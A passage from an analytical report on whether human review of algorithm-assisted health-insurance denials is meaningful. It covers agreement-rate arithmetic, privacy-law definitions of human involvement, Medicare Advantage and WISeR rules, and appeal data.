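The Senate's finding that nursing-facility denials rose steeply at UnitedHealthcare doesn't settle this either. UnitedHealth says coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that at least some used it before then. The timing is therefore consistent with the tool having increased denials, but naviHealth's reviewers may also have applied the criteria more strictly than their predecessors.

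### Denial letters written in advance

Software or a nurse can draft a denial as well as recommend it, and Debby Day described nurses doing this at Cigna. A prepared letter affects how much work each decision takes, which helps explain why Day and Cigna disagreed about whether denying or approving was quicker.

Suppose a director needs two minutes to read a summary, five minutes to write a denial and two minutes to explain why a nurse's recommendation was wrong.

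| Starting point | Time to approve | Time to deny |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation or draft | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Nurse recommends denial and supplies the letter | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Same, but the director doesn't read the summary | Not possible with a proper reason | A few seconds |

Cigna's argument that approval is quicker holds for the first row, and Day's argument that denial is quicker holds for the second. The last row matters most for a hurried reviewer, who can agree with the recommendation without reading anything but has to read something to find a reason to disagree. A call to the treating doctor would make some denials take longer.

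Prepared wording may also make a wrong denial more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were much more likely to give up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. A draft denial that repeats the policy's language and points to a gap in the record, as Cigna's letter to Nick van Terheyden did, could have the same effect.

Templates can make letters clearer and more consistent, and a director who doesn't have to write each letter can spend longer on the record. That extra time is lost if the insurer responds by allowing less time for each case.

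### Why agreement rates prove little

A high rate of agreement between an insurer's doctors and its software does not by itself prove that the software is accurate, as the insurer might claim, or that the doctors are rubber-stamping its recommendations, as a critic might.

In a hypothetical example, software recommends 1,000 denials, and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 70 of the wrong ones and confirms the other 930 recommendations, which gives an agreement rate of 93% and lets 30 wrong denials through. A hurried reviewer catches only 5 and confirms 995, which gives an agreement rate of 99.5% and lets 95 wrong denials through.

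If the software were much better, with only 7 of its 1,000 recommendations wrong, a careful reviewer who caught 5 of them would also agree with it 99.5% of the time, but only 2 patients would be wrongly denied. A low agreement rate is no more informative. Someone who reversed 70 of the original 1,000 denials at random would match the careful reviewer's 93% agreement rate on them, but would on average catch only 7 of the wrong ones.

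| Invented case | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones caught | Correct ones reversed | Agreement | Wrong denials issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, weaker software | 100 | 70 | 0 | 93% | 30 |
| Hurried reviewer, weaker software | 100 | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 95 |
| Careful reviewer, accurate software | 7 | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 2 |
| Random reversals, weaker software | 100 | 7 | 63 | 93% | 93 |

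For a reviewer who never reverses a correct denial, the relationship is:

agreement rate = 1 − (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones caught)

If reviewers confirm 99.5% of recommendations, then the share of recommendations that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers catch, is 0.5%. The software could be wrong in 10% of cases, with reviewers catching 5% of the errors, or wrong in 0.7% of cases, with reviewers catching about 71%. Finding out which requires a separate estimate of how often the software is wrong, for example from doctors who judge a sample of cases without seeing its recommendations.

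Review times can rule out some explanations for a high agreement rate. A reviewer who spent one second on each case could not have read the medical record, and so could not have found errors that were visible only there. The agreement rate would then be high whether the software was excellent or poor.

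## What makes a confirmation meaningful and how to verify it

A medical director's confirmation of a denial is meaningful if the director would probably have noticed an error in the recommendation and acted on it. If the director would have signed despite an error, the signature adds nothing, even when the denial is right. A very short review time can prove that the director didn't check the denial, but a long one doesn't prove that they did, because a director may spend 20 minutes on a file without seriously considering that the recommendation could be wrong.

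### Five conditions

A reviewer can catch errors only with access to the relevant facts. For an individual determination, these usually include the medical record, because billing codes leave out much that could change the decision. To see why a fact matters, the reviewer also needs medical training and some knowledge of what the software or the nurse tends to miss. Finally, the reviewer needs enough time to take in the facts and think about them.

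Reviewers also need authority to disagree that they can use in practice. A medical director may be allowed to overrule a nurse but fall behind on a productivity target by taking the time to do so. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that insurers may have pressured employees to follow machine recommendations, even though every insurer insisted that humans made the final denials.

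The remaining condition is that the reviewer has a real chance of disagreeing when the recommendation is wrong. A reviewer with the full record, plenty of time and complete authority may still accept everything out of habit or automation bias. An insurer can supply the records, training, time and authority, but it has to test its reviewers to learn how they respond to bad recommendations.

### How privacy laws define human involvement

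Some of the most detailed definitions of meaningful human review come from data-protection law, which restricts certain decisions that computers make about people. European and British regulators have had to decide when a human's part in a decision is too small to count, though their rules don't govern how a US insurer treats US patients.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every automated decision. European regulators ruled this out in 2017 guidelines that require meaningful involvement and "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, holding that a credit score can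 itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a software recommendation to deny a claim could itself be the decision if the person who signs the denial nearly always follows the recommendation.

The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 by automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Because the regulator found these decisions fully automated, the case gives little guidance on how much human involvement would have been enough.

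In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. An early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member governments, seems to have dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but it still has to reach a deal with the European Parliament, so the existing article remains in force.

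The UK has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026, and now allows most automated decisions if the organization provides safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use health data. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

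The UK regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described meaningful human review in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system and its limitations, take account of the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. The organization should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

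The draft covers facts, competence and authority, but sets no minimum review time and no test of whether reviewers ever disagree with the software. In a 2019 blog post, the ICO had warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they really assessed its output (summarized in Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019).

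Two passages in the draft bear on the argument that Cigna's doctors exercised their judgement when they wrote the coverage policy. ICO says that designing a system doesn't count as human involvement, because it happens long before the system decides anything about a particular person. On that view, writing the policy doesn't count as reviewing anyone's claim. But ICO also says that software may not be making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Cigna could say the same of PxDx, but the comparison would be weak, because the shop's rule depends only on the type of card, whereas whether a patient needed a test can depend on facts that PxDx doesn't have.

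The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on May 29, 2026. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Organizations seem to need the guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that they apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

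California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions, which the state approved in September 2025. Businesses have to comply from January 1, 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A director who signs a batch without looking at the claims would not count. However, California's privacy law exempts most medical information protected by federal health-privacy rules, so the new rules probably won't reach most coverage decisions.

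### Four reviews compared

The table applies the conditions to four kinds of review, assuming that a qualified doctor does each one.

| Review | Facts seen | Time | Authority to disagree | Chance of catching an error | Meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch sign-off averaging 1.2 seconds per claim | Billing codes at most | Far too little | On paper | Almost none | No |
| 30-second check of one clear criterion | One marked page | Enough | Yes | Good for that criterion | Yes, if nothing else matters |
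| Four minutes with a prepared summary | Summary and a page or so of the record | Tight | Depends on targets | Depends on what the director checks | Sometimes |
| Long review by someone who never disagrees | Whole record | Plenty | Apparently | Unknown | Unproven |

The batch sign-off fails even if the director is an excellent doctor, because the director has no chance to use that skill on most of the claims.

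A 30-second check can be adequate. Suppose a policy covers a repeat bone-density scan only after two years, and a nurse has marked the page showing that the patient's last scan was 14 months ago. The director confirms that the page belongs to the right patient, reads the date and signs. But if the policy makes an exception for people taking steroids, the director also has to find out whether this patient takes them, which may mean going through the whole file.

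In four minutes, a director can read a short summary and about a page and a half of the original record, and should use the time with the record to look for evidence against the stated reason for denial. If, according to the summary, the patient never tried physical therapy, the director should check the notes most likely to mention it. Rereading the summary instead would take as long and catch much less. The director must also be free to take more than four minutes if they find reason for doubt in those notes.

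Reviewers who never disagree are the hardest to assess. Suppose one has confirmed 200 recommended denials in a row. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong and the reviewer caught half of those, about 2.5% of decisions would be reversals. The probability of seeing none in 200 would be 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so probably either fewer than 5% of the recommendations were wrong or the reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors. If only 1% of the recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would go 200 cases without a reversal about 37% of the time. A long run of agreement is therefore suspicious only if there is independent evidence that the recommendations contain errors.

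### Whether appeals catch the errors

Appeals could leave most wrong denials in place, though an insurer might argue that they correct the mistakes of a quick first review. At the 5% appeal rate that Cigna expected for PxDx, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand without another review. Suppose 10% of the denials were wrong, and patients with wrong denials appealed 20% of the time, four times the average rate. Even if all their appeals succeeded, 24,000 of the 30,000 wrong denials would remain.

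Those claims were for cheap tests that patients had already received. People appeal more often when they are denied prior authorization for expensive care. In June 2026 the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published two reports on post-acute care in Medicare Advantage, based on requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. The figures below come from those reports and from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column multiplies the appeal rate by the reversal rate.

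| Facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Of every 100 nursing facility denials, patients appealed 18 and won about 17. If more than about a fifth of the other 82 were also wrong, appeals missed more errors than they corrected. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* raises the same concern about unappealed denials.

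The 95% figure doesn't mean that 95% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and they may send records that the first reviewer never had. KFF also suggests that insurers may have a strategic motive for reversing denials. If an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's quality rating. Insurers that expect few appeals may find it easier to reverse a denial when someone does appeal.

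The reversal rate is even higher at some companies. Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing-facility denials that naviHealth had issued, and UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of those its members appealed. An appeal process that reverses almost every denial hardly distinguishes good denials from bad ones, and neither does a first review that confirms them all. Unless patients appeal only the clearest mistakes or supply crucial new records, reviewers at one or both stages aren't judging cases properly.

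Appeals also come after the harm has begun. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. For a similar reason, the UK ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes "human involvement", a person's role while the decision is being made, from "human intervention", a review that someone requests afterwards. An automated decision is still automated even if someone can request a human review later.

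### When accurate software makes a check wasteful

If software is almost never wrong, checking each of its recommendations takes a lot of work for little benefit. The cost of finding an error can be estimated as:

hours per error caught = minutes per review ÷ (60 × share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones caught)

A reviewer who takes four minutes per case and catches 70% of errors needs about one hour to find each error if 10% of recommendations are wrong. The time rises to 9.5 hours if 1% are wrong and 95 hours if 0.1% are wrong. It would be absurd to spend 95 hours of a doctor's time correcting one refusal of a vitamin D test, but 9.5 hours seems reasonable to prevent a wrong refusal of a nursing-facility stay, which costs Medicare about $16,000 on average.

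So the objection is correct for cheap services and very accurate software. But an insurer first has to show that its software is that accurate, and it can't do this by counting how often its own doctors agree with the software.

An overall figure can also hide errors concentrated among a few patients. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of nursing-facility requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Part of the gap may be justified, because some residents can get enough care where they live. But if many of the residents' denials were wrong, an average across all patients would greatly understate the problem.

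If an insurer establishes that its software is accurate enough to work without human review, the honest course is to disclose that the software made the decision.

### Patients who are waiting

Slower reviews could also harm patients by delaying their treatment. This is a serious concern in prior authorization, where a backlog will build up if an insurer gives its doctors more time per case without hiring more of them. It doesn't apply to PxDx, because those patients have already had their tests and only the payment is delayed.

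But insurers can approve requests quickly and take extra time only over proposed denials. Wrong denials also cause delays. If more careful review adds a day to each of 100 proposed denials for nursing-facility care, patients wait 100 more days in total. If each wrong denial that a patient later overturns delays care by six days, the review has to prevent about 17 of them to break even, which is how many patients overturned per 100 denials in the HHS OIG data. The review would also help people who were wrongly denied and never appealed, who may otherwise go without the care.

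A full day's delay is a pessimistic assumption, because reading a ten-page file takes only about 13 minutes longer than the four minutes in Cigna's records. Most of the delay would come from understaffing. However, patients whose denials are correct would wait longer for a "no", and some of them need that answer to arrange other care.

### Ways to test whether review is real

An insurer can log which files a reviewer opens and for how long. Logging is inexpensive and can settle some disputes immediately, because a doctor who never opened the record didn't rely on it. But logs can't show whether the reviewer read the files, since someone can open every page and answer email while the files are open. An insurer can also turn the log into a productivity target, as Debby Day said Cigna did with its handle times.

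A minimum time per case is easier to enforce, since software can disable the signature button until the time is up. But reviewers could respond by opening several cases at once, and a four-minute minimum could become the normal time even for cases that need 17. Comparing a doctor's total denials with total hours worked is harder to cheat, because nobody can work more hours than there are in a day. That comparison would have exposed 121,000 denials in two months without any record of individual cases.

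Planted test cases measure the share of wrong denials that a reviewer catches, which is the most important thing to know. The insurer adds fictional files with known errors to the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewer reverses. A precise estimate requires a fair number of files. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 61% to 79%. An insurer could cheat by planting only glaring errors, and reviewers may learn to recognize files that look too tidy. Past denials that an external reviewer overturned, with the names and dates changed, would make more realistic tests.

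In a blind first reading, the reviewer decides before seeing the recommendation. This protects against anchoring but takes longer, so an insurer might use it for only a sample of cases. If only proposed denials reach medical directors, they can infer the recommendation even when the screen doesn't show it, so the insurer would have to mix in cases that the software or a nurse had been ready to approve. Reviewers could also enter a placeholder answer to get to the recommendation and then change it, so the system should save both answers.

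Outside auditors can judge a sample of denials from the records. HHS OIG did this for a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage, and its experts found that 13% of prior authorization denials and 18% of payment denials were errors, according to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' professional association. The errors came from both manual and computerized reviews. These estimates are much better than appeal results because the auditors didn't depend on patients to complain. Still, an insurer could take more care while it expects an audit, or influence the result if it chooses the sample or pays the auditor. Audits are also slow. The data in HHS OIG's 2026 reports were two years old at publication.

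HHS OIG recommended that CMS collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. According to KFF, CMS is piloting more detailed reporting this year and expects to require it from 2027. Such data would show unusual denial rates but not whether reviewers had read the files. The senators' letter to UnitedHealthcare has a similar limitation. In it, they made 14 requests for records, counts and policies, including measures to stop software from unduly influencing clinicians, but didn't ask directly how many of the software's wrong recommendations those clinicians catch.

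An insurer can also limit what its software may recommend. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) describes such a system from Anterior, a company that sells prior authorization software. The program reads the patient's documents and the insurer's guideline, then recommends either approval or escalation to a human. Because it never recommends denial, the next reviewer has no denial to confirm.

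The company compared the program's output with nurses' decisions in 7,166 real cases covering 27 guidelines. It counted an error when the program approved a case that the nurse escalated, or the reverse. Error rates were similar for men and women, for older and younger adults, and for richer and poorer patients. The samples were too small to determine whether error rates differed by race. But the test uses the nurses' decisions as the standard, so a mistake made by both the nurse and the program counts as correct. It also covers only the decision to escalate, not the medical director's later decision on whether to deny.

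An insurer could undermine this design by setting the program to escalate more cases than its doctors can read. A hurried director may then start to read "escalate" as "deny", particularly if the screen lists the criteria the program couldn't confirm. Prior authorization, which Selvaraj and colleagues call a reversible process, is in practice reversible mainly for patients who appeal.

No single method is enough, but some cover each other's weaknesses. A reviewer can fake a log by leaving files open, but that won't help them catch a planted error. An insurer that plants only easy errors may still do badly in an outside audit.

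### What proper review would cost

Cigna could have afforded to have doctors spend four minutes on each of its 300,000 PxDx denials. The reviews would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 63 full-time doctors over two months. At an illustrative $150 an hour, they would have cost $3 million, or $10 per denial, while Cigna expected to save about $135 on each denied nerve test. Even a 17-minute review would have cost only about $43.

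But PxDx claims arrive without the patient's medical record, so four minutes of reading would be of little use unless someone first obtained the record. At $200 each, in line with what former Cigna executives said conventional processing costs, 300,000 reviews would cost $60 million. The denials would save about $40 million if each saved as much as denying a nerve test.

Reviewing a sample would take far less time. Doctors could read 1,000 ten-page files in about 280 hours, and if they found that 10% of the denials were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. Cigna could then correct its list of accepted diagnoses. Nobody would have checked the denials outside the sample, so Cigna would have to pay those claims or tell the patients that software had applied a coverage rule.

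## What federal rules require of the human reviewer

Federal rules cover the reviewer's qualifications and, in some programs, the facts behind the decision, but the main rules set no minimum time for reading a case. Their time limits are deadlines for answering the patient, so an insurer can meet a seven-day deadline even if its doctor spends one second on the file.

The requirements are strictest in Medicare Advantage and loosest for the first decision in an employer plan.

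| Coverage | Who must review a medical denial | What the reviewer or insurer must consider | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other suitable professional | Coverage criteria, medical history, doctor's recommendations, clinical notes | Deadline only |
| Traditional Medicare, services in the WISeR pilot | A licensed clinician | Medicare's existing coverage rules | 72-hour target for an answer |
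| Employer plan, first decision | No clinician required | The plan's terms | Deadline only |
| Employer plan, appeal | A new decision-maker, who consults a health professional | Everything the patient submits | Deadline only |

### Who reviews a Medicare Advantage denial

Under the regulation 42 CFR 422.566(d), a Medicare Advantage insurer that expects to fully or partly deny a service on medical grounds must first have a physician or other appropriate health professional review the decision. CMS explained this requirement to insurers in its *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). The reviewer needs expertise in a field "appropriate for the services at issue" and must know Medicare's coverage criteria. FindLaw's copy of the regulation asks only for "sufficient medical and other expertise", which is probably older wording, and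 also requires a current, unrestricted US license. The reviewer doesn't always have to be a doctor, so a physical therapist might qualify to review a denial of physical therapy.

Another regulation, 42 CFR 422.101(c), lists what the insurer must base its decision on. The current text on the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, includes Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and the clinical notes. The insurer must also involve its medical director "where appropriate".

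These rules seem to exclude a 1.2-second review, since nobody can take in a medical history in that time. But the insurer must consider the notes and the professional must review the denial, and neither regulation expressly requires the professional to read the notes personally. An insurer could argue that it complied because a nurse read the whole file and a doctor then looked over the nurse's conclusion. That argument is reasonable if the doctor spent four minutes with a good summary, but poor if the doctor spent a second, because a review has to involve some examination of the case. The insurer can't make the argument if nobody opened the record.

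The regulation also requires a professional's review only when the insurer already expects to deny. The reviewer therefore usually confirms a proposed denial instead of deciding afresh, which makes automation bias and anchoring more likely. The rule does not require reviewers to assess even a sample of cases before seeing the proposed decision.

The same standards apply when insurers review claims after treatment. CMS had heard that some insurers described their checks on hospital bills as "payment" reviews rather than coverage decisions, and it rejected that description. A qualified professional must review any decision to refuse a bill for lack of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. An insurer that approved the treatment in advance generally can't refuse to pay for it later on medical grounds, unless it has good cause to reopen the decision or reliable evidence of fraud.

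A system like PxDx would therefore be hard to defend in Medicare Advantage if the medical directors saw only the billing codes, which contain neither the doctor's recommendation nor the notes. CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, and it made no exception for cheap services. This weakens the insurer's best argument, which is that traditional Medicare lets its contractors deny some claims by computer when a clear policy settles the matter.

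CMS checks compliance through audits. It planned for its 2024 audits to cover insurers serving about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. Physicians would re-examine a selection of denied requests, and auditors would check that the insurers' reviewers had suitable expertise. CMS's list of what auditors would check did not include review times or records of which files a reviewer opened. CMS can respond to violations with warning letters, corrective action plans, fines or a ban on enrolling new members.

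The rule for Medicaid managed care, 42 CFR 438.210, is looser. It requires a person with appropriate expertise in the patient's needs to make any decision to deny a requested service or authorize less than was requested.

### What Medicare Advantage insurers may do with algorithms

CMS allows insurers to use algorithms and AI in coverage decisions but holds the insurers responsible for the result. Its guidance in effect lets software contribute to a denial but not be the only basis for it.

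One of CMS's examples closely resembles the dispute over nH Predict, although CMS does not name the tool. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition and find that they no longer meet Medicare's requirements for that level of care. In the fast appeal process for patients whose care is about to end, the insurer must prove that its decision is correct.

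CMS takes the same approach to hospital admissions. Software alone can't justify refusing an admission or downgrading it to an "observation" stay, a type of outpatient care. CMS also considers it a violation to decide coverage from a larger set of data instead of the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes. That seems to allow a program that uses the patient's own record, though a professional would still have to review any denial it proposed.

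A sole-basis rule is weak because it bars only denials based on the forecast alone, so a brief human review can satisfy it. If a medical director sees the forecast, opens the patient's record for a minute and agrees that the stay should end, the forecast was not the only basis for the denial, even if it had convinced the director before they opened the record. An auditor could detect this by judging the case independently, but not by asking whether a human took part.

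CMS also requires insurers to publish any coverage criteria of their own, and software may not change those criteria over time or apply unpublished ones. This limit could matter more as insurers adopt systems that learn from data, because a model trained on past denials might break it without anyone intending it. If past reviewers had often refused rehabilitation to patients over 85, for example, the model could learn to recommend denial for such patients, even though no published policy mentions that age. To notice the discrepancy, a reviewer would have to compare each recommendation with the written criteria rather than just confirm it.

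### The AI safeguards CMS dropped

The Biden administration proposed additional AI safeguards for Medicare Advantage, to take effect in 2026. According to Patil and Graham in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, the safeguards would have prohibited insurers from discriminating against members when using AI. In April 2025, under the Trump administration, CMS (2025) announced that it would not adopt them. National Law Review attributes this and other omissions at least partly to a presidential order on deregulation and reports that CMS will keep considering rules on AI.

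The decision changed little for the human reviewer. The proposal addressed unequal treatment, not how carefully anyone checks a denial, and the existing requirements for a qualified reviewer and an individual determination stayed in force. Insurers also remain subject to the ACA's ban on discrimination, which CMS mentioned in its 2024 guidance when it told them to check their tools for bias before using them.

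The next annual rule removed a related check. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026), a fact sheet from April, lists no new AI safeguards. It does list several requirements that were dropped for the committees that review each insurer's prior authorization policies every year. The committees no longer have to include a member with expertise in health equity or publish an annual analysis of how the policies affect disadvantaged groups. That analysis might have revealed a group of patients whose denials deserved a closer look, though it could not have shown whether a doctor read a file.

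On November 20, 2026, CMS proposed its rule for 2028. The main changes concern quality ratings, provider networks and payments to insurance agents, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *A Tale Of Two Quality Programs* (2026). CMS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

### AI contractors in traditional Medicare

The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot brought prior authorization to some mostly outpatient services that traditional Medicare used to cover without it. It began on January 1, 2026, and is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include spinal steroid injections for back pain, knee arthroscopy for arthritis, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for treating wounds. Published counts range from 13 to 41 services, probably because some sources divide them more finely. CMS excludes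 emergencies, services that require a hospital stay, and treatments for which delay would pose a substantial risk.

Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists one contractor for each state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. A provider can ask the contractor for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. Treating first avoids the wait but risks an unpaid bill.

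CMS says that AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment. A licensed clinician has to recommend any refusal, using standardized and evidence-based procedures. *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, an article by health economists in The Independent, describes the software itself as denying requests, which contradicts CMS's account. Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* said that requiring a clinician is too weak a safeguard, because clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to software. The experiments on automation bias support this concern, but they can't show how often WISeR's own clinicians defer.

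The contractors' pay makes the concern more serious. CMS pays them a share of the savings from the care they deny, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). Jeannie Fuglesten Biniek, a Medicare policy expert at KFF, told The Spokesman-Review's *Pilot program aims to cut waste in Medicare with AI* that the arrangement "essentially incentivizes them to deny requests". However, CMS says it will penalize contractors for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates.

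A rough calculation shows how large this incentive could be. Medicare spent an average of $21,200 on each skin substitute service in 2024, by KFF's count. If a WISeR contractor kept 10% of the savings, an illustrative share, it would earn $2,120 for a denial. Twenty minutes of a clinician's time at $150 an hour would cost $50. At Cigna, a careful review of a cheap test could cost more than the denial saved. A WISeR contractor could easily afford a careful review, but it would lose the $2,120 if the clinician approved the service.

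The penalties are meant to counter this, and their effect depends on whether CMS identifies incorrect denials. Appeal rates don't capture careless denials that patients never appeal, so CMS would also need outside clinicians to review a random sample of denials.

### How CMS defends the pilot

When CMS announced WISeR, agency head Mehmet Oz said it would combine "the speed of technology and the experienced clinicians". Its stated aims are to cut waste and protect patients from unnecessary and often costly procedures. CMS also argues that traditional Medicare's payment system encourages overtreatment by paying doctors more when they do more. It says WISeR doesn't change Medicare's coverage rules and only checks compliance with them earlier.

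Spending on skin substitutes is the best evidence for CMS's position. KFF found that average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on all the pilot's services in 2024. Such a steep increase is a good reason to check these claims before paying them.

It is a weaker reason to check the other services, on which Medicare spent about $2 billion altogether. If the problem with skin substitutes is their price, Medicare could also pay less for them, which wouldn't require reviewing individual patients. But prior authorization can address treatment that particular patients don't need, which a lower price can't.

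### What happened in the pilot's first year

The early months were difficult for many patients and doctors. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who gets a spinal injection for back pain every quarter. In February, Curry drove two and a half hours to the clinic, where he learned that the injection now needed approval. He had to return about a month later, which brought his driving time for one treatment to ten hours.

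The Washington Post found delays, technical faults and inappropriate denials in all six states, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that requests took two weeks, compared with the 72 hours CMS intended. Doctors in Arizona spent more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange a conversation with a reviewer, then waited weeks for it.

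Some of these problems also appear in CMS's own records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the agency for documents about the pilot and received about 1,800 pages in November 2026. According to EFF, they show that in the first three months CMS asked at least four of the six contractors to explain or plan corrections for problems such as late responses, technical failures and poor communication with providers. EFF blames a rushed schedule, since the pilot began six months after CMS announced it. The requests show that CMS was monitoring its contractors, at least for problems that providers could see. But that kind of record wouldn't reveal when a clinician confirmed a wrong recommendation in seconds, because the error doesn't cause a late response.

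In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt. The other 38% could still be approved later, because doctors can send missing documents and try again. Cohere Health, the contractor there, says that its technology only automates approvals and is never used to deny care. The 62% figure is compatible with that statement if clinicians handled the requests that the software did not approve.

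Patients are also receiving fewer of the services. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those elsewhere, before and after the pilot began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports their finding that, from January to June 2026, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and visits for the remaining services fell by 19.5%. Based on the underlying numbers, the overall drop was about 16%.

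The comparison with other states makes it likely that the pilot caused much of the decline. But the study counted visits, not denials, so the missing visits include patients whose doctors never asked for approval and patients still waiting in June. Some people may also have rushed to get treatment before January, which would make the later drop look larger. HPPR interviewed an Oklahoma woman who was worried about the pilot and chose to have shoulder surgery earlier than expected. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missed care was wasteful or necessary.

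If CMS judges WISeR by savings alone, it could count a wrongly refused injection as a success. To find out whether human review works, CMS would need to know how often the contractors' clinicians reject a recommendation to refuse payment, and how often they are right to do so. Records of how long they spend on each case would also help.

### Employer plans and the UMR case

The Labor Department's claims regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, sets the procedure for self-funded employer plans. The ACA's rule on claims and appeals (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) extends that procedure to most policies that insurers sell.

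The claims regulation does not require a clinician to take part in a first decision. The plan has 72 hours to answer an urgent request, 15 days for other prior authorization requests and 30 days for a bill after treatment, with extensions in some cases. If it refuses a claim as medically unnecessary, it must explain to the patient the clinical judgement behind the refusal, or offer to provide an explanation free on request. The explanation must apply the plan's terms to the patient's medical circumstances.

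The requirements become stricter on appeal. Someone new must decide the appeal, and that person can't be a subordinate of whoever made the first decision. The new decision-maker must consider everything the patient has submitted and may not defer to the earlier denial. If the denial involved medical judgement, the decision-maker must also consult a health professional trained in the relevant field who didn't advise on the first decision and doesn't work under anyone who did.

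Federal law guarantees patients in employer plans a fresh review by someone who consults a health professional, but only if they appeal. Cigna expected patients to appeal 5% of PxDx denials, so the other 95% would never reach that review.

The right to an explanation gives patients a stronger argument against code matching. A plan that has looked only at billing codes can't honestly explain how its policy applies to a patient's circumstances, because nobody examined them. The plan may also have promised in its documents that a doctor will decide, which is an issue in the private lawsuits against Cigna.

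The ACA rule bars plans and insurers from hiring, paying, promoting or dismissing reviewers based on how likely they are to support denials. A productivity target like the one Debby Day described does not obviously break this rule, because it rewards speed whether the doctor approves or denies. If denying is quicker, as Day said, the target could still encourage doctors to deny.

The Labor Department has challenged bulk denials in court. In the settled case mentioned earlier, the department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth Group company that administers self-funded plans, in 2023 over its automatic denials of claims for urine drug tests and emergency-room visits. Patients had already received this care, so the case, like PxDx, concerned claim review after treatment.

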